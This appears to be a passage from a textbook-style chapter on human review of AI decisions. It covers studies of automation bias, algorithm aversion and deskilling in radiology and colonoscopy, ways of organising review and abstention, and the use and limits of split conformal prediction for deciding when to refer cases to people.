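The dispatcher can't check 300 routes in an hour, but a program can check the driving hours and pass on only the plans that break a rule. The analyst has no similar help, because no program can check whether a payment is honest. Formal authority to overrule the model may also mean little, because staff will learn to follow the model if a manager questions every decision to overrule it and never a decision to follow it.

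### Following wrong suggestions

Radiologists have better evidence than most reviewers, but they are still prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

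| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have graded correctly without one. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

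*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison and used the real errors of a commercial product. Ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which had missed cancer in 14 of them. On those 14, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on parts of these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The round with AI always came second, so something else may have changed between the rounds, although remembering the images should have improved the results.

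On the 14 healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they were not simply copying it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such scan, with marks that the software had scored at 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the scan without the software, but only two did when they could see its marks. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the software influenced the readers in both cases, helpfully in one and harmfully in the other.

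In another 2026 experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The rate was about half that in a round with heat maps, but this round came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

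Inexperienced readers are usually more vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries with and without AI. Among scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they could see the alarms. The very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases.

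These experiments include far more AI errors than a hospital should encounter, so they are weak evidence of how often patients come to harm. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, found that correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. On those figures, the feedback improves average accuracy if it is right more than 4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8), or 26%, of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback, the threshold is about 42%. Any product worth buying would exceed both thresholds, so automation bias is a poor argument against using AI at all. It is still a strong reason not to rely on a reviewer to catch the remaining errors, and it supports the FDA's doubt that users notice when a device has become worse.

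### Ignoring correct outputs

Reviewers can also reject correct outputs, an error often called algorithm aversion or disuse. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, had two radiologists and Lunit's software assess the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the first two columns of figures below, and the third is calculated from them.

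| Who flagged the scan | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, but not the software | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

When only the software had flagged a scan, the radiologists recalled the woman a third as often as when only one radiologist had flagged it. Yet the recalls that followed a software flag were over six times as likely to reveal cancer. This suggests that the radiologists trusted the software too little, although they presumably recalled the women with the clearest signs, so further recalls would have been less likely to find cancer. The researchers acknowledge that the software may flag signs that radiologists find harder to see. They plan to count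 the interval cancers among women who were not recalled, which will show how many of the rejected flags were right.

The software's opacity probably contributes to the problem. A colleague who flags a scan can explain her concern, but the panel may see nothing at the spot the software marked. Researchers can test whether radiologists distrust the software itself by hiding whether a person or the software made each mark, as *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* did for half of its 220 cases.

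Fraud analysts have a more ordinary reason to ignore a model when nearly all of its alerts are false, as they are at the bank where alerts have a precision of 7%.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on software for long enough may lose the ability to judge cases without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). Software can mark suspected growths on the live video.

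*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

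Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall, but loss of skill is only one of several others:

- The patients differed. Those in the second period were younger (a median of 59 instead of 62) and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.
- The centres became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI.
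- The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that this could greatly affect how many adenomas they found.
- The largest falls occurred at the two centres with the highest initial rates. Unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, because luck often contributed to them.

The examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the centres had any software, although this difference could be due to chance. Lost skill could explain the drop only if the software failed to make up for the loss, so a change in patients or workload is at least as plausible.

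A Norwegian trial had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

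The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one, so the trial does not rule out a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials. Meanwhile, hospitals can track how many adenomas each doctor finds, as Zhou's department at Stanford does, and compare examinations with and without the software.

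### Organising the review

One way to keep an AI result from influencing a reviewer is to hide it until she has recorded her own judgement. The MASAI radiologists knew the AI risk score, but first read the images without other help from the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing any AI result. Scans with a top risk score went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the score.

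Having radiologists read a scan before they see the software's advice may help less than supporters hope. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who decided first and then saw the altered advice still changed a correct judgement to match it in 33.9% of cases. The 36.1% figure for advice shown beforehand measures something slightly different, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a large benefit. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless recommends reading first, and writing one line whenever the radiologist overrules the software or defers to it over their own reading. This record would at least let a hospital count how often radiologists were wrong to change their minds and find the kinds of scan on which the software fails.

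Planted test cases give reviewers faster feedback. Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test screeners. A cancer screening programme could mix in old scans with cancers that the software missed and tell the radiologist straight away whether she found them. Adding ten of these to every 1,000 scans would increase the work by 1%. After 50 planted scans, a radiologist who had caught 70% of the cancers would know her detection rate to within about 13 percentage points. The programme would have to keep the planted scans out of its patient records so that nobody received a recall letter by mistake.

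Planted cancers might also keep radiologists more alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, according to Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In breast screening, the case for planting cancers is based more on this reasoning than on measured results.

Limiting workload gives reviewers enough time for each case. The bank that flags 10,790 payments per million would need about 237 hours to review them at 79 seconds each, the pace of the retailer's analysts working without a score. Ten analysts who each review payments for six hours a day have 60 hours. They could spend 20 seconds on each payment, or review a quarter of them at the 79-second pace while the bank asks the customers who made the rest for extra authentication. The software's marks also add to reading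 time. In the Lunit experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, which adds 15 minutes per 100 mammograms.

### Sending only some cases to people

A model can be allowed to abstain, which means leaving the decision on a case to a person or another procedure. The simplest method uses two thresholds. For example, a shop might accept payments with a fraud probability below 2%, block those above 30% and have staff review the rest.

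*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of dividing 4,021 liver cancer screening images between radiologists and two models, one that detected lesions and one that decided whether to recall the patient. In the best arrangement, radiologists checked the images in which the first model found no lesion and those for which the second would not have recalled the patient. They reviewed 45.5% of the images, 2,192 fewer than if they had read them all. Sensitivity was within the accepted margin of the original procedure's, and specificity was higher.

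This arrangement has radiologists look for cancers that the software wrongly cleared, the errors that would do most harm. The remaining errors are therefore mainly needless recalls and cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. But in the Lunit experiment, sensitivity fell sharply on cancers that the software had missed, which are the ones radiologists would need to catch here. A hospital would get closer to the simulated result if its radiologists did not know the software's conclusion.

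ChestLink divides the work the other way round and issues the all-clears itself. Although it would have left 91.5% of patients to radiologists in the Danish test, about one in 13 of its own reports would have been wrong.

Referral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Wolfe calculates that if software removed half the healthy women from a screening queue, the share with cancer would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.8%, so radiologists would still be looking for something very rare.

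### Choosing the cut-off by conformal prediction

A network's confidence may be poorly calibrated, so it is an unreliable basis for deciding when to abstain. Conformal prediction corrects for this using cases with known answers. It requires no assumptions about the model, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so it is suitable for opaque models.

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains step by step. Suppose a model gives probabilities for three causes of breathing failure, and a hospital will accept a 10% error rate.

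1. The hospital sets aside 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses whose records played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each patient, it subtracts the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis from 1. A result near 0 means that the model was confident and right, and a result near 1 means that it was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. Call this 90th smallest value *q*, and suppose it is 0.70.
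4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*, here 0.30.

With *n* calibration cases and an error rate *α*, *q* is the value in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number. The hospital can then use the model's answer when the list contains one diagnosis and refer the patient when it contains more.

| Patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Chronic lung disease | List | Action |
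|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Pneumonia | Model answers |
| B | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 | Pneumonia, heart failure | Refer |
| C | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | All three | Refer |

The list contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, and at most 91% if there are no ties. This works because the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones. If the hospital could calculate the new patient's result and sort it in with theirs, it would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It has a 90% chance of landing in one of the first 90, and if it does, the correct diagnosis is on the list.

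The guarantee holds even for a useless model, but its lists would be so long that the hospital would refer almost everyone. The method also works for forecasts. If the 90th smallest of 99 past errors was 25 crates, a forecast of 120 crates becomes a range of 95 to 145.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all patients and all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With only 99 calibration cases, the true figure for one hospital could easily be 85% or 94%. A thousand cases would bring it much closer to 90%.

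The 90% target is also an average, so it is not guaranteed for each group. If nine-tenths of patients are scanned on a new machine, the lists could contain the correct diagnosis for 93% of them and only 63% of the rest, and still meet the target. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to fall short for hard subgroups and exceed the target for easy ones. The hospital can calculate a separate *q* for each machine, but it needs calibration cases from each.

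For rare diseases, the guarantee can be as misleading as accuracy. In breast screening, software that listed only "no cancer" for every woman would far exceed a 90% target while missing every cancer. Calibrating separately on scans with cancer and healthy scans makes the guarantee also apply to women who have cancer.

The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among the cases the model answers alone. If the model answers 600 of 1,000 cases and refers 400, all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 600, an error rate of 16.7%. To limit this rate, a hospital needs a related method called selective classification, which sets the cut-off according to the errors among the cases the model answers.

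Finally, the guarantee fails when the data shift, because new patients are no longer interchangeable with the calibration cases. For example, a new scanner might make the model less certain of correct diagnoses. If 25% of patients then have results above the old *q*, the lists contain the right answer only 75% of the time. Someone has to check the lists against confirmed diagnoses to detect this, because the calculation doesn't show it. Adjusted versions exist for covariate shift, but they need a good estimate of how the inputs have changed.

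The assumption routinely fails for fraud because criminals look for payments that a model confidently accepts. The list for such a payment has only one entry, "honest", so the payment never reaches an analyst. A bank that refers only uncertain payments should also send its analysts a small random sample of payments the model was sure about.
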